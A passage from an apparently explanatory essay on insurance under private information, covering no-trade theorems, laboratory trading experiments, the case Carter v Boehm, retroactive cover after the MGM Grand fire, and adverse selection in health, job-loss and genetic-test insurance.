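| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

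The first bettor cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. The first bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, and the second knows only that it is 2 or 3. Given what they know, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so both accept the bet if neither thinks about the other.

When the first bettor sees "3 or 4", the second's acceptance reveals which it is, even though the second would seem to like the bet at both. The reasoning starts at signal 5, where the first bettor knows the signal and refuses. A second bettor who sees "4 or 5" can therefore get the first bettor to agree only at 4, where the bet is bad for the second, and so should refuse too. If the first bettor sees "3 or 4" and the second accepts, the signal must then be 3, where the odds are even. The bet is worth nothing at that signal, and anyone who dislikes risk even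 slightly will decline it.

Disagreement about what a signal means can make trade possible again. Morris imagines a forecaster who thinks her signal is right three-quarters of the time, while her partner thinks it is right two-thirds of the time. He will pay her $24 if her forecast is right, and she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. She expects to gain $18 − $15 = $3, and he expects to gain $20 − $16 = $4. Both want the bet, even though both know that only she has seen the signal.

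Public news can have the same effect. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which two traders with square-root utility each start with 5 units of a good in every one of three states. They have no risk to insure, but after interpreting the same imprecise news differently, both prefer to bet against each other. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) identifies a condition on a security, called threshold verifiability, that rules out such open disagreement about its value whatever the traders' prior beliefs. If the condition fails, infinitely many combinations of prior beliefs allow trade.

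The common version of the theorem assumes that traders started with identical beliefs. Morris notes that this is a problem if they never held identical beliefs at any earlier time. Feinberg showed in 2000 that the assumption then amounts to saying that people cannot have common knowledge that they are willing to trade, which is what the theorem was meant to prove. The farmers avoid this circularity because they did start with the same odds on the same coin.

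### Do people draw the inference?

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, tested the theorem on 280 people, most of them students at University College London. They ran seven versions of a small market, each with five groups of eight people. Participants traded an asset worth between 0 and 100 pence. Its value was the sum of two clues and random noise. Before trading, participants spent 30 rounds predicting the value from the clues, to learn how the two were related.

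Thirty rounds of trading followed. In the main versions, half of each group saw one clue and half saw the other. Each person named a buying price and a selling price, and could trade with the four people who had the other clue. If one person's buying price was above another's selling price, they traded at the midpoint.

In some versions, one trader's profit was always the other's loss, so rational traders should not have traded. In others, each trader also received 5 pence per trade, so both could gain. The table shows the share of pairs that traded.

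| Version of the market | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no gains from trade | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, 5 pence each per trade | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| More noise, no gains from trade | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| More noise, 5 pence each per trade | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| More noise, no gains, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| More noise, no gains, one trader in each pair sees both clues | 23.5% | 11.5% |

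At the start, people in low-noise markets traded nearly as often without gains as with them, so they had not reasoned their way to the right answer. They then learned from losing money. After a losing round in the low-noise market without gains, traders widened the gap between their buying and selling prices by about 9.6 pence more than they did after a round without trades. Where each trade paid 5 pence, they widened it by only 3.4 pence more. Winning had much less effect than losing.

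More noise slowed this down, probably because traders found it harder to tell a bad strategy from bad luck. In the last 15 rounds of the noisier markets, pairs did not trade significantly less often when there were no gains from trade than when there were. Trade was significantly less common without gains among pairs whose clues were far apart, where private information mattered most. Some of the remaining trade had nothing to do with private information, since about one pair in ten traded even when everyone had seen both clues. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that some people traded because they were bored.

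The versions that paid 5 pence per trade are more like the farmers' problem, because both sides had a real reason to trade. Angrisani and colleagues calculated that, with little noise, fear of the other side's information should have limited trade to at most about 14% of pairs. The limit would have been only 2% with a payment of 2 pence, and 43% with 8 pence. But more than 30% of pairs actually traded in most rounds. People with very low clues kept buying and people with very high clues kept selling, and both lost money on these trades on average. These trades were rare, though, and the same people made enough on their other trades to profit overall.

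So private information prevented less trade in this market than it would have among fully rational traders. The result may not apply to insurance, because the participants gained a fixed payment and were not protecting themselves against a risk.

Angrisani and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with betting games in which several steps of reasoning should persuade players not to bet. Sonsino and colleagues found in 2002 that players bet often and were slow to stop. When Søvik repeated the experiment in 2004 with higher stakes and some other changes, players bet much less, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps of reasoning. If Bo knows that Ada has looked, his problem is easier than the players' because he only has to ask when she would say yes.

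## How insurance law treats an outcome one side already knows

Bo can protect himself by refusing to sign, but an insurer that refused every customer who might know something would soon have no customers. The law therefore requires people to disclose what they know. The leading English case, from the 1760s, concerned a fort that had already fallen when its governor's brother insured it. News from Asia then took half a year or more to reach London.

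### Carter v Boehm

Roger Carter ran Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post on the coast of Sumatra. He also traded on his own account, and later testified that he had £20,000 of goods there. In September 1759, with Britain and France at war, he asked his brother George in London to insure him against an attack. AILA's *French attack heralds hallmark of British law* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that he was "now more afraid than formerly" that the French would come.

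The letter reached George in the middle of April 1760. On 9 May he bought a policy for £400 from Charles Boehm, a merchant and a director of the Bank of England. It would pay £10,000 if a foreign enemy took the fort between 16 October 1759 and 16 October 1760. The French had already landed at the fort on 3 April, as the historian Pearson recounts in *Carter v Boehm*, but neither George nor Boehm could have known this.

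Boehm refused to pay. According to the law report of *Carter v Boehm* (Court of King's Bench, 1766), which swaps the Carter brothers' names, he complained that nobody had told him how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack. He did not object that the fort had fallen before he signed. A jury of merchants found for Carter, and the court, led by Lord Mansfield, refused Boehm a new trial.

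Mansfield reasoned that the customer usually knows the special facts of a risk and the underwriter has to trust him. If the customer withholds such a fact, even by mistake, the policy is void because the underwriter has taken on a different risk from the one he agreed to. The duty to disclose binds underwriters too. *The History of Insurance* reprints a passage in which Mansfield imagined an underwriter who insures "a ship on her voyage, which he privately knew to be arrived". Mansfield would let the customer sue for the return of the premium.

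But the customer need not mention what the underwriter already knows, ought to know, or has chosen not to ask about, and either side may stay silent about matters that both can judge for themselves. These exceptions decided the case. Mansfield accepted that most people who dealt with India knew the state of the fort. An underwriter in London in May 1760 could also judge the danger from the French better than the governor could have in Sumatra the previous September.

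The most awkward evidence for Carter was a letter he had received in August 1759, which reported that the French had planned to attack the fort the year before but had dropped the idea. Mansfield thought an abandoned plan was irrelevant to the risk. Pearson notes that Mansfield may have given the letter too little weight, since it prompted Carter to review the fort's defences, and he asked for insurance less than six weeks after receiving it. An insurer would want to know about news that leads someone to seek insurance. Still, Pearson finds plenty of evidence that people in London had known for years how vulnerable the settlement was.

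In *Carter v Boehm*, Mansfield also accused Boehm of bad faith. Boehm knew that Carter must have had some reason to worry, yet he "signed this policy, without asking a question". If Carter's silence made the policy void, Boehm would profit if the fort survived and pay nothing if it fell. This is much like the nitpicking insurer, which also looks for an excuse not to pay after the loss.

### Lost or not lost

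Merchants had the same problem with ships that George Carter had with the fort. A ship might sink or reach port months before anyone at home heard about it. So they insured ships and cargoes "lost or not lost", which meant the policy held even if the voyage had already ended.

Under the UK's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, the insurer must pay on these policies even if the loss happened before the parties made their contract, unless the customer knew of the loss at that time and the insurer did not. Under the general principle, which lawyers call the known-loss rule, nobody can collect on a loss that they secretly knew about when they bought the cover.

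Such a policy makes sense because an outcome neither side knows is as uncertain to them as one that has not happened yet. If Ada and Bo's coin had landed yesterday and stayed under a cup, pooling would be worth as much to them as before the toss. But if Ada has loaded the coin, agreeing before the toss does not protect Bo.

Governor Carter knew on 9 May that the fort had fallen, but he had asked for the insurance more than seven months earlier, and no message from him could have reached London in time to affect what George did. Boehm therefore faced the same odds as if the governor had known nothing.

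Under section 6 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, someone with a "lost or not lost" policy can recover even if they acquired their stake in the cargo only after its loss, unless they knew of the loss when they took out the insurance and the insurer did not.

Section 84 covers the opposite case, in which the ship had already arrived safely when the contract was made. The insurer keeps the premium unless it knew of the arrival. An insurer acting in good faith needs to keep it because premiums from safe voyages pay for the lost ones.

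The Act doesn't need rules for the other two cases of one-sided knowledge, because a merchant who knows that a ship is safe will not pay to insure it, and an insurer that knows the ship is lost will not agree to cover it.

### Insuring a fire after it has happened

If both sides know about a loss, neither is deceiving the other, but there is normally nothing left to insure. An exception is when people know that a disaster has happened but not what it will cost.

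On 21 November 1980, a fire at the MGM Grand Hotel in Las Vegas killed 85 people and injured about 700. According to a court opinion published by Leagle, the hotel faced more than 3,000 liability claims but had only $30 million in liability cover. Within a few weeks, MGM had bought more cover for the same fire. *Informational Asymmetries in Retroactive Insurance* (Venezian and Fields, 1987) examines that purchase.

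The new policy covered what MGM would owe to the victims. Accounts of its size differ. *The Cases We Remember*, by Shernoff, the lawyer who later represented MGM, gives $120 million, while *Catastrophic Events and Retroactive Liability Insurance* (1991) gives $170 million. MGM paid a $40 million premium for the $120 million of cover, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *What would Kirk Kerkorian have told MGM Resorts International*.

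MGM could now replace a large part of an unknown bill with a known one. The insurers hoped to invest the premium for years before the claims fell due. At an interest rate of 15%, for example, $40 million grows to about $122 million in eight years, enough to pay the full $120 million, but to only $53 million in two years.

Interest alone cannot explain why both sides wanted the deal, because MGM could have invested the $40 million itself. The deal may have helped partly by sharing risk, since a group of insurers can bear a huge, uncertain bill more easily than one hotel company. The two sides may also have disagreed about how long the claims would take. Each could then expect to profit at the other's expense, like the forecaster and her partner in Morris's example, though one of them had to be wrong.

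The insurers were the ones disappointed. MGM settled claims, the insurers refused to reimburse it, and MGM sued. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Retroactive insurance analysis* reports that the insurers had counted on high interest rates and lengthy litigation, but the order to pay came after two years. A settlement fund eventually distributed $223 million to victims, according to UNLV Special Collections and Archives, though MGM was not the only defendant.

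Even if neither side had secret knowledge when they signed, MGM could influence the outcome afterwards, a weakness the farmers' coin does not have. MGM had some control over when it settled and for how much, and once it had insurance, it had less reason to hold out.

### What a court can prove

A duty to disclose works only if someone can show what the other side knew. In the American case *Johnson v. Phoenix Ins. Co*, a jury had to decide whether a man had heard of a loss before he ordered insurance on it. Two witnesses swore that he had. The jury also heard evidence about the witnesses' characters and the man's, the day the mail left for Philadelphia, and how quickly a messenger could have ridden the 65 miles (fourteen hours). The judge told them that the policy was void if the man had known of the loss, or merely heard of it, before ordering the insurance.

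Cancelling the deal is a weak deterrent when proof is this hard to find. Suppose a court will cancel any deal that Ada signs after looking at the coin, and that Bo, who suspects nothing when he signs, can later prove that she looked with probability p. If Ada cheats, she stays out on heads and keeps her 100 sacks. On tails she signs, and ends up with 25 sacks if Bo can prove it and 62.5 if he can't. Her expected utility is

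½ × 10 + ½ × (5p + 7.906(1 − p)) = 8.953 − 1.453p.

Honest pooling gives Ada an expected utility of 7.906, so she does better by cheating unless p, the chance that cheating is proven, is above about 0.72. Once she has looked and seen tails, she loses nothing by signing, because the worst a court can do is leave her with the 25 sacks she already had. If a proven cheat also has to forfeit 10 sacks, Ada does better to be honest whenever p is above about 0.52.

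### Facts and judgement

Even perfect proof would not help Bo if Ada were better at predicting the weather. Suppose both farmers can see the same clouds, so Ada hides no fact from Bo, but only she can use them to forecast the weather, and she is right 80% of the time. She joins the pool only when she expects a dry year, which would favour Bo. If he suspects nothing, her expected utility is 8.453 and his is 6.953, which is worse than the 7.5 he would have without a deal.

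Carter's lawyer argued that a customer has to disclose facts but "not the ideas or speculations" he forms about them. Mansfield took a similar view and treated the governor's fear of a French attack as mere speculation, even though the governor had put it in writing and bought insurance because of it.

Drawing the line here makes sense because people have less reason to study a risk carefully if they must share their conclusions with the other side. Pearson thinks Mansfield wanted to make underwriters find out more about the risks they took on. But the rule doesn't protect Bo from a partner who can predict better than he can without any secret facts, and his only defence is to be wary of her offers.

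### The present rule in the UK

The *Insurance Act 2015* now governs disclosure by businesses, which must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before signing. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2016) explains that a business must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. The business must also present the information clearly and not overwhelm the insurer with data.

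Much of Mansfield's scheme survives in the *Insurance Act 2015*. The customer need not disclose what the insurer already knows or ought to know, and the Act presumes that insurers know whatever is common knowledge or would be familiar to any insurer in that line of business. An insurer in Boehm's position today would therefore struggle to complain that nobody had mentioned the war with France. Under section 3, a material statement of fact must be substantially correct, while a statement of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith.

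CILA's *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024), a guide for loss adjusters, notes that customers cannot present facts they do not know. But the Act treats people as knowing anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming, and it requires a business to make a reasonable search of the information available to it.

The consequences of a breach have changed more than the duty. An insurer that proves a deliberate or reckless breach can still cancel the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. For other breaches, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the missing information. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim payment in proportion. Under this rule, if Boehm had shown that a fair presentation would have led him to charge £800 instead of £400, he would have owed Carter £5,000 instead of £10,000.

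Consumers have a lighter duty under a separate 2012 Act. They must take reasonable care not to mislead the insurer, but they do not have to volunteer information. Some laws go further and restrict what information insurers may use, for example by banning the use of genetic tests.

Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* argues that the balance of information has shifted since 1766, when an insurer in London had to rely on its customers for news of distant risks. Fenchurch, which takes the policyholder's side, sees the 2015 Act as a correction to rules that had come to favour insurers too much. But the duty of fair presentation binds only the customer, and the Act abolished either side's right to cancel a policy because the other had not shown the utmost good faith. A merchant whose underwriter secretly knew that the ship was safe can still recover the premium under section 84 of the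 1906 Act, but no equivalent section covers a homeowner whose insurer secretly knew that the house would not burn, so the homeowner would have to rely on the general law on fraud and misrepresentation.

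## Adverse selection: when one party knows only part of the outcome

One party to an insurance contract rarely knows the outcome in advance, but it often has a better idea of the odds than the other. Someone who has been feeling unwell is more eager to buy health insurance than someone who feels fine, and the insurer can't easily tell them apart. Adverse selection is the tendency for a contract to attract the people who, given what they privately know, gain most from it. It usually does less damage than certain knowledge of the outcome, because some risk remains that both sides may still want to share.

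Suppose Ada hears a forecast of the coin toss instead of seeing the result, and the forecast is right with probability r. Bo knows she has heard it and how reliable it is, but not what it predicted. The forecast is worthless if r is 0.5 and as good as seeing the result if r is 1.

### How good the forecast can be

Start with the usual terms, under which the lucky farmer gives up 37.5 sacks. If the forecast is heads and Ada stays out, her expected utility is 10r + 5(1 − r), or 5 + 5r. Pooling gives her 7.906 whatever happens, so she signs if

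5 + 5r < 7.906, which means r < 0.58.

She always signs after a forecast of tails. If r is below 0.58, she signs whatever the forecast, so Bo learns nothing from her signature and the forecast does no harm. If r is higher, she signs only after a forecast of tails. Bo can work this out, so he knows that if she signs, he can expect 5 + 5r from keeping his own harvest. That is more than 7.906, so he refuses.

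The farmers can still pool a smaller amount. After a forecast of heads, a small equal transfer lowers Ada's utility by about 0.05 per sack with probability r and raises it by about 0.1 per sack with probability 1 − r. She agrees if r is below two-thirds.

They can go further by changing the price. Let Ada pay a sacks on heads and Bo pay b sacks on tails, where both amounts are small. Ada signs after a forecast of heads if

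r × 0.05a < (1 − r) × 0.1b, which means a/b < 2(1 − r)/r.

If she would sign after either forecast, Bo still considers heads and tails equally likely, so he gains if 0.1a > 0.05b, which means a/b > 1/2. A ratio a/b can satisfy both farmers only if r/(1 − r) < 4, or r < 0.8. The 4 is 2 × 2, because each farmer values a sack twice as much after a bad harvest as after a good one.

At r = 0.7, for example, Ada could pay 4 sacks on heads and Bo 6 on tails. Her expected utility rises from 8.5 to 8.529 after a forecast of heads and from 6.5 to 6.837 after a forecast of tails. Bo's rises from 7.5 to 7.540. These terms favour Ada, and Bo accepts them to keep her in the deal. When he suspected her of having seen the coin, he needed terms in his own favour to compensate for the chance that she would back out.

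Once r reaches 0.8, no single contract that Ada would sign whichever forecast she hears is worth anything to Bo. But the farmers can write a contract meant only for a forecast of tails. At r = 0.9, Ada would pay 67.5 sacks on heads and Bo would pay 7.5 on tails. This guarantees her 32.5 sacks and him 92.5. Without the contract, their gambles are worth 30.25 sacks to her and 90.25 to him, so both gain. Ada would never sign this contract after a forecast of heads, so Bo can infer from her signature that the forecast was tails, and the terms already allow for that.

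In general, the surplus from such a contract is

50 × r × (1 − r) sacks.

That is 8 sacks at r = 0.8, 4.5 at r = 0.9 and 0.5 at r = 0.99. It reaches zero at r = 1, when Ada becomes the cheating insurer and no contract works.

| Accuracy of the forecast, r | A deal that can still help both farmers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.58 | Full pooling, whatever the forecast |
| 0.58 to 0.67 | Smaller equal transfers, whatever the forecast |
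| 0.67 to 0.8 | Small transfers on terms that favour Ada, whatever the forecast |
| 0.8 to 1 | A contract that Ada signs only after a forecast of tails |
| Exactly 1 | Nothing |

With an imperfect forecast, Ada may accept a deal that also helps Bo, because neither of them knows how the coin landed.

Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, make the same distinction in a different setting. A buyer and a seller each have private information about an asset, and their combined information determines exactly what it is worth. They prove that the two should never trade, even if the seller dislikes risk much more than the buyer does. If some uncertainty remained after they pooled their information, the seller's wish to get rid of it could outweigh the fear of being cheated.

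### Akerlof's used cars

The farmers' problem involves one informed person and two possible forecasts. The best-known model of adverse selection has many informed people, who leave the market one group at a time. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes an imaginary used-car market in which each seller knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality.

In his example, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. If nobody could judge quality, every car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and each sale would create a gain of 0.5.

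But the owners do know. Suppose the price is 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, so the average quality on sale is 0.75, and a buyer values such a car at only 1.125. If the price falls to 1.125, more owners withdraw, and the average drops to 0.5625, which is worth about 0.84 to a buyer. At any price, the average quality on sale is half the price, so buyers value the cars at three-quarters of what they would have to pay, and nobody buys.

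This unravelling depends on the worst cars being nearly worthless. If quality ran from 1 to 2, every owner would be willing to sell at a price of 2. The average quality would be 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so all the cars would sell.

Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its price to cover its costs, its healthiest customers leave, and its average cost per customer rises again. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65 did. Retirement could explain some of the drop, since the most common kind of medical insurance was group cover, which favoured people healthy enough to work. He concluded that public insurance for the old might be worth its cost even if each of them would have been willing to pay a fair price for a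 private policy.

Once Ada has seen the coin, she knows which side of the bargain will lose, whereas a car in Akerlof's market can be worth more to the buyer than to the seller whatever its quality. But buyers there can't tell what price to pay. Akerlof's traders are also indifferent to risk, so they lose an ordinary gain from trade, while the farmers lose insurance.

### Contracts that sort customers

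Akerlof's sellers could only sell a whole car or keep it, but an insurer can sell different amounts of cover at different prices. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what happens when insurers compete in this way for customers who know their own risks.

Suppose many farmers have Ada's harvests and tastes, and each has heard a private forecast that is 80% reliable. Half of them therefore face a 20% chance of a bad harvest, in which they would lose 75 sacks, and the other half face an 80% chance. They buy insurance from risk-neutral companies, which compete until they just break even. A company that knew the forecasts would charge low-risk farmers 15 sacks for full cover, leaving them with 85 in any year, and would charge high-risk farmers 60, leaving them with 40.

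An insurance company that can't tell low-risk farmers from high-risk ones can't sell full cover for 15 sacks, because every farmer would buy it and the average claim would be 37.5 sacks. It can't charge everyone 37.5 either, because low-risk farmers wouldn't buy at that price. They would be left with 62.5 sacks, and going uninsured is worth 81 to them.

Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that if the market settles, each group gets a separate contract. High-risk farmers get full cover for 60 sacks. Low-risk farmers get cheap cover, but too little to attract high-risk farmers. With these numbers, a low-risk farmer pays about 1.1 sacks in a good year and receives about 4.4 in a bad one. A high-risk farmer would value that contract the same as a guaranteed 40 sacks, so has no reason to switch.

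Farmers reveal their risk by the insurance they buy, but as a result the low-risk ones go almost uninsured. Their position is worth 81.7 guaranteed sacks, compared with 81 if they had no insurance and 85 if the companies knew each farmer's risk. The high-risk farmers gain nothing from this loss, since they would get 40 sacks whether or not the companies knew. If they admitted to being high-risk, the low-risk farmers would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

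The market may never settle on a stable set of contracts. Suppose only 5% of the farmers are high-risk. Full cover for everyone would cost 17.25 sacks per farmer, and the low-risk farmers would prefer the 82.75 sacks this leaves them to the small contract. A company could attract everyone from the separate contracts by selling full cover for slightly more than it costs. But a rival could then offer slightly less cover at a lower price, which would attract only the low-risk farmers and leave the first company insuring the high-risk farmers at a loss. With these numbers, the separate contracts are stable only if at least about 12% of the farmers are high-risk.

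This result assumes that nobody can buy more than one policy, an assumption Rothschild and Stiglitz themselves called objectionable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let companies and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they had sold and bought, and found that the market then always has an equilibrium. Everyone buys the same basic policy, and high-risk customers add an undisclosed second one, at a price that reflects their own risk, to reach full cover.

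These customers know how likely a loss is, but not whether it will happen, so the high-risk farmers can always buy full insurance at a fair price. As forecasts improve, the market approaches the limiting case. At 95% accuracy, the low-risk farmers pay 0.06 sacks for a contract that pays out only about 1.2 if they have a loss, and the high-risk farmers pay 71.25 sacks to insure the 75 they stand to lose. At 100%, the low-risk farmers have no loss to insure and the high-risk farmers are certain to have one.

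### When no contract can work

Economists who followed Rothschild and Stiglitz generally found that somebody would always buy insurance. Insurers, however, turn some people away at any price. In the United States, the four largest sellers of individual health insurance rejected one in seven applications between 2007 and 2009. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, asks why the insurers did not charge these applicants more instead.

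His answer starts with a person who has a privately known probability p of suffering a loss. Any cover that attracts this person will also attract everyone with a higher risk, so its price has to reflect the whole group. Let E be the average risk of everyone whose risk is p or higher. The group's price exceeds the person's own fair price by a factor of

T(p) = [E / (1 − E)] × [(1 − p) / p].

The most that the person will pay for a first small amount of cover depends on how much more an extra unit of wealth is worth after a loss than without one. For a farmer with square-root utility who would have 25 sacks after a loss and 100 without one, the ratio of these values is 0.1/0.05, or 2. No menu of contracts can make insurance possible if T(p) is at least as large as this ratio for everybody who isn't certain to suffer the loss.

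In the example with 80% forecasts, T is 4 for a low-risk farmer, who would have to share a price with the high-risk farmers, so the two groups never buy the same policy. For a high-risk farmer, T is 1 because no one has a higher risk, and insurance is possible. If the farmers' risks are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, T(p) is 1 + 1/p, which is 3 for a farmer with a 50% risk and about 2.1 for one with a 90% risk. T is always above 2, so no farmer can buy any insurance.

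The total collapse requires some people to be arbitrarily close to certain of a loss. Without them, the group with the highest risk could buy cover at its own fair price, just as some contract exists for Ada and Bo whenever r is below 1. Hendren points out that this requirement matters less in practice. If setting up a contract costs money, an insurer won't offer one that appeals to only a few people, so a market can collapse even if nobody is close to certain of a loss.

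### Rejected applicants

To test the theory, Hendren needed to know what people privately knew about risks that nobody would insure. He used data from 1993 to 2008 from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of mostly older people. Interviewers asked people, for example, to estimate the percent chance that they would move to a nursing home in the next five years, and later interviews recorded whether they did. He studied long-term care, disability and life insurance, and used insurers' guidelines to identify people they would have rejected. Long-term care insurers, for instance, rejected people who had had a stroke.

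People often answer such questions with 0, 50 or 100, so Hendren tested whether the answers helped predict what happened, rather than treating them as true beliefs. He controlled for the health and personal details that an insurer could see. The answers did help predict outcomes for people whom insurers would reject, but in all three markets he found no statistically clear sign of private knowledge among people who could buy insurance.

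Hendren then estimated how much more than a fair price rejected people would have to be willing to pay for an insurer to break even. The markups were 82% for long-term care, 66% for disability and 42% for life insurance, which he judged more than people would plausibly pay. Fewer than a quarter of the people insurers would reject for long-term care entered a nursing home within five years, so they still had a risk to insure. He suggests that healthy people are much alike, while sick people differ in ways that an insurer can't see. For example, an insurer may be unable to tell which stroke patients have children who will look after them, though the patients themselves know.

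Earlier studies compared people who had bought insurance with people who had not, and found little adverse selection. This may be because insurers had already rejected the people among whom it would have been worst. But the argument relies on an estimate of what people would pay for policies that nobody sells. Finkelstein notes in the lecture slides *Asymmetric Information* (2025) that insurers may have other reasons for rejecting people, such as fear of bad publicity or regulation if they charged sick people very high prices.

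Finkelstein also describes an experiment that avoids this problem by creating the missing market. Fischer, Frölich and Landmann worked with a lender in rural Pakistan whose 6,461 client households, in 502 villages, already had compulsory hospital insurance for the borrower and spouse. They offered voluntary cover for other family members at randomly chosen prices. In some villages, clients could pick which relatives to insure, and they tended to pick those in poorer health. The researchers estimated that a company that had to break even would insure only about 15% of the eligible relatives on these terms, compared with 54% where clients had to insure all of their dependants or none. The all-or-none rule worked by preventing clients from using their private knowledge to choose among relatives, much as Ada would give up her choice if she promised to sign whatever the forecast showed.

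### Knowing that your job is at risk

Private companies sell insurance against death, fire and illness, but hardly any against losing a job. In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), Hendren applied the same method to this gap, using 26,640 survey responses from people in 3,467 households. The respondents, whose average age was 56, gave the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months.

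On average, workers put their chance of losing their job at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost it. Still, among people with similar jobs, pay and personal details, someone who answered 50% was about 4 percentage points more likely to lose their job than someone who answered 0. People also acted on what they knew. Spouses of workers who expected to lose their jobs were more likely to start working, even when the worker kept the job. In a second survey, with an average age of 41, households spent 2.7% less on food one to two years before the main earner became unemployed.

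Hendren used that early drop in spending to estimate what insurance would be worth. In that period, people learned only about a tenth of what there was to know about their coming unemployment. If learning a tenth cut spending by 2.7%, learning all of it would cut spending by nearly 30%. Using a standard figure of 2 for relative risk aversion, he concluded that people would pay about 60% more than a fair price. A more traditional method, based on the drop in spending when people lost their jobs, gave a markup of 16% to 26%.

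Neither figure is enough. Hendren estimated that people would have to pay a markup of at least 70% before insurers could make a profit, and his more precise but less cautious estimates were above 300%. The 70% minimum is close enough to 60% that the conclusion depends partly on how much people dislike risk. Experience fits the larger estimates better. PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed customers who knew their own situation better than an insurer could. Hendren roughly calculated that a later product, IncomeAssure, charged more than six times the fair price.

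He sees this as a possible reason for governments to make all workers pay into a common scheme. A compulsory scheme can cover workers at a price that those with the safest jobs would refuse, because they can't leave when they learn their jobs are secure.

### Genetic tests

A genetic test can turn a vague suspicion about future illness into near certainty. The clearest case is Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable disorder that slowly destroys movement and thought. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Since 1993, a test has been able to show for certain whether they carry it, and anyone who does will develop the disease unless something else kills them first. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and many patients spend years in a nursing home.

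Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, studied about 1,000 Americans who had an affected parent but had no symptoms and had not taken the test when they joined. Researchers surveyed them again about every nine months, and about 10% took the test over the following years. The study compared how many people had long-term care insurance:

| Group | Share with long-term care insurance |
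|---|---|
| General population, mostly older | 10% |
| People with an affected parent | 25% |
| People whose test showed that they carry the mutation | Close to 50% |

The most convincing comparison is among people who took the test, because chance alone decides who inherits the mutation. Ownership was 30 percentage points higher among those who learned they carried it than among those who learned they did not, and most of the difference appeared after the test. But this group was small, and Oster and colleagues had to infer the test results from people's later symptoms or what they said about their own chances.

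Carriers can still buy insurance because they are rare. The disease affects roughly one person in 10,000, so an insurer selling to a stranger is like Bo when q, his suspicion that Ada has seen the coin, is close to zero. Oster and colleagues calculated that a monopoly insurer would sell to everyone at one price as long as few customers were certain to need care. Once those customers reached about 3% of the total, it would abruptly switch to a price that only they would pay. Separate contracts in the style of Rothschild and Stiglitz could not help, because an insurer has nothing to sell to someone who is certain to claim.

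At the time, only about 0.1% of people would have learned that they were in this position, even if everyone eligible for a relevant test had taken one. Oster and colleagues therefore found that customers as a whole still benefited from keeping their results private. Above 3%, however, people at low risk would gain if insurers could see test results, because they could buy cover again. People at high risk would lose nothing, because they would already be paying the full cost of their care.

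Governments differ on how far insurers may use genetic information. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using it to refuse people or set their premiums, but the act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In the UK, a 2018 code agreed between the government and the Association of British Insurers lets insurers ask for the result of only one predictive test, the one for Huntington's disease, and only from people who want more than £500,000 of life insurance. These applicants may know their outcome with near certainty, and the large policies make that private knowledge most expensive for insurers.

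### When the insurer knows more

When an insurer knows more about a risk from its data than the customer does, it has the information advantage that the customer has in ordinary adverse selection. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this inverse selection.

In their model, each side knows something the other does not. The customer knows a personal fact, such as whether a disease runs in the family. The insurer knows the correlation between that fact and a second, hidden cause of illness. Suppose half of all people have the family history and half have the hidden cause. If the two are unrelated, a customer with the family history has a 50% chance of having the hidden cause. If their correlation is 0.8, the chance is 90%, and if it is −0.8, the chance is 10%. Only the insurer therefore knows whether the family history indicates a high or low risk.

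Customers who learned from the insurer's contracts that they were low-risk would no longer overpay, and Brunnermeier and colleagues found that the insurer does best by revealing very little. It still offers different contracts to people with different family histories, but those contracts hardly vary with what it knows about the correlation, and in many cases they don't vary with it at all.

Brunnermeier and colleagues find a different result when customers believe whatever the insurer tells them about the correlation. The insurer then always reports the highest or lowest possible value, whichever suits it. Low-risk customers buy more cover than they need, and high-risk customers often get none.

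In this model, making the insurer publish what it knows before it offers contracts would help customers by guaranteeing them some benefit from the trade and making the amount of cover vary less between them. But it can reduce the total gain that the insurer and the customer share. Competition also protects customers, even if the rival insurers have no special data, because the better-informed insurer then has to match an ordinary contract.

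Laboratory evidence suggests that customers may infer too little from what others do. Carrillo and Palfrey tested their no-trade result on 86 Princeton students, who played 20 rounds each. A buyer and a seller each saw a private number from 0 to 100, and the two numbers together determined an asset's worth. The students should never have traded, but they did so in 16% to 32% of rounds, depending on the version. The sellers usually lost money, because buyers accepted mainly when their own number was high. The students showed little sign of learning from experience, although they saw the other side's number after every round. Carrillo and Palfrey could explain part of this by assuming that people ignore the link between what others know and what they do. Brunnermeier and colleagues' less careful customers make the same mistake.

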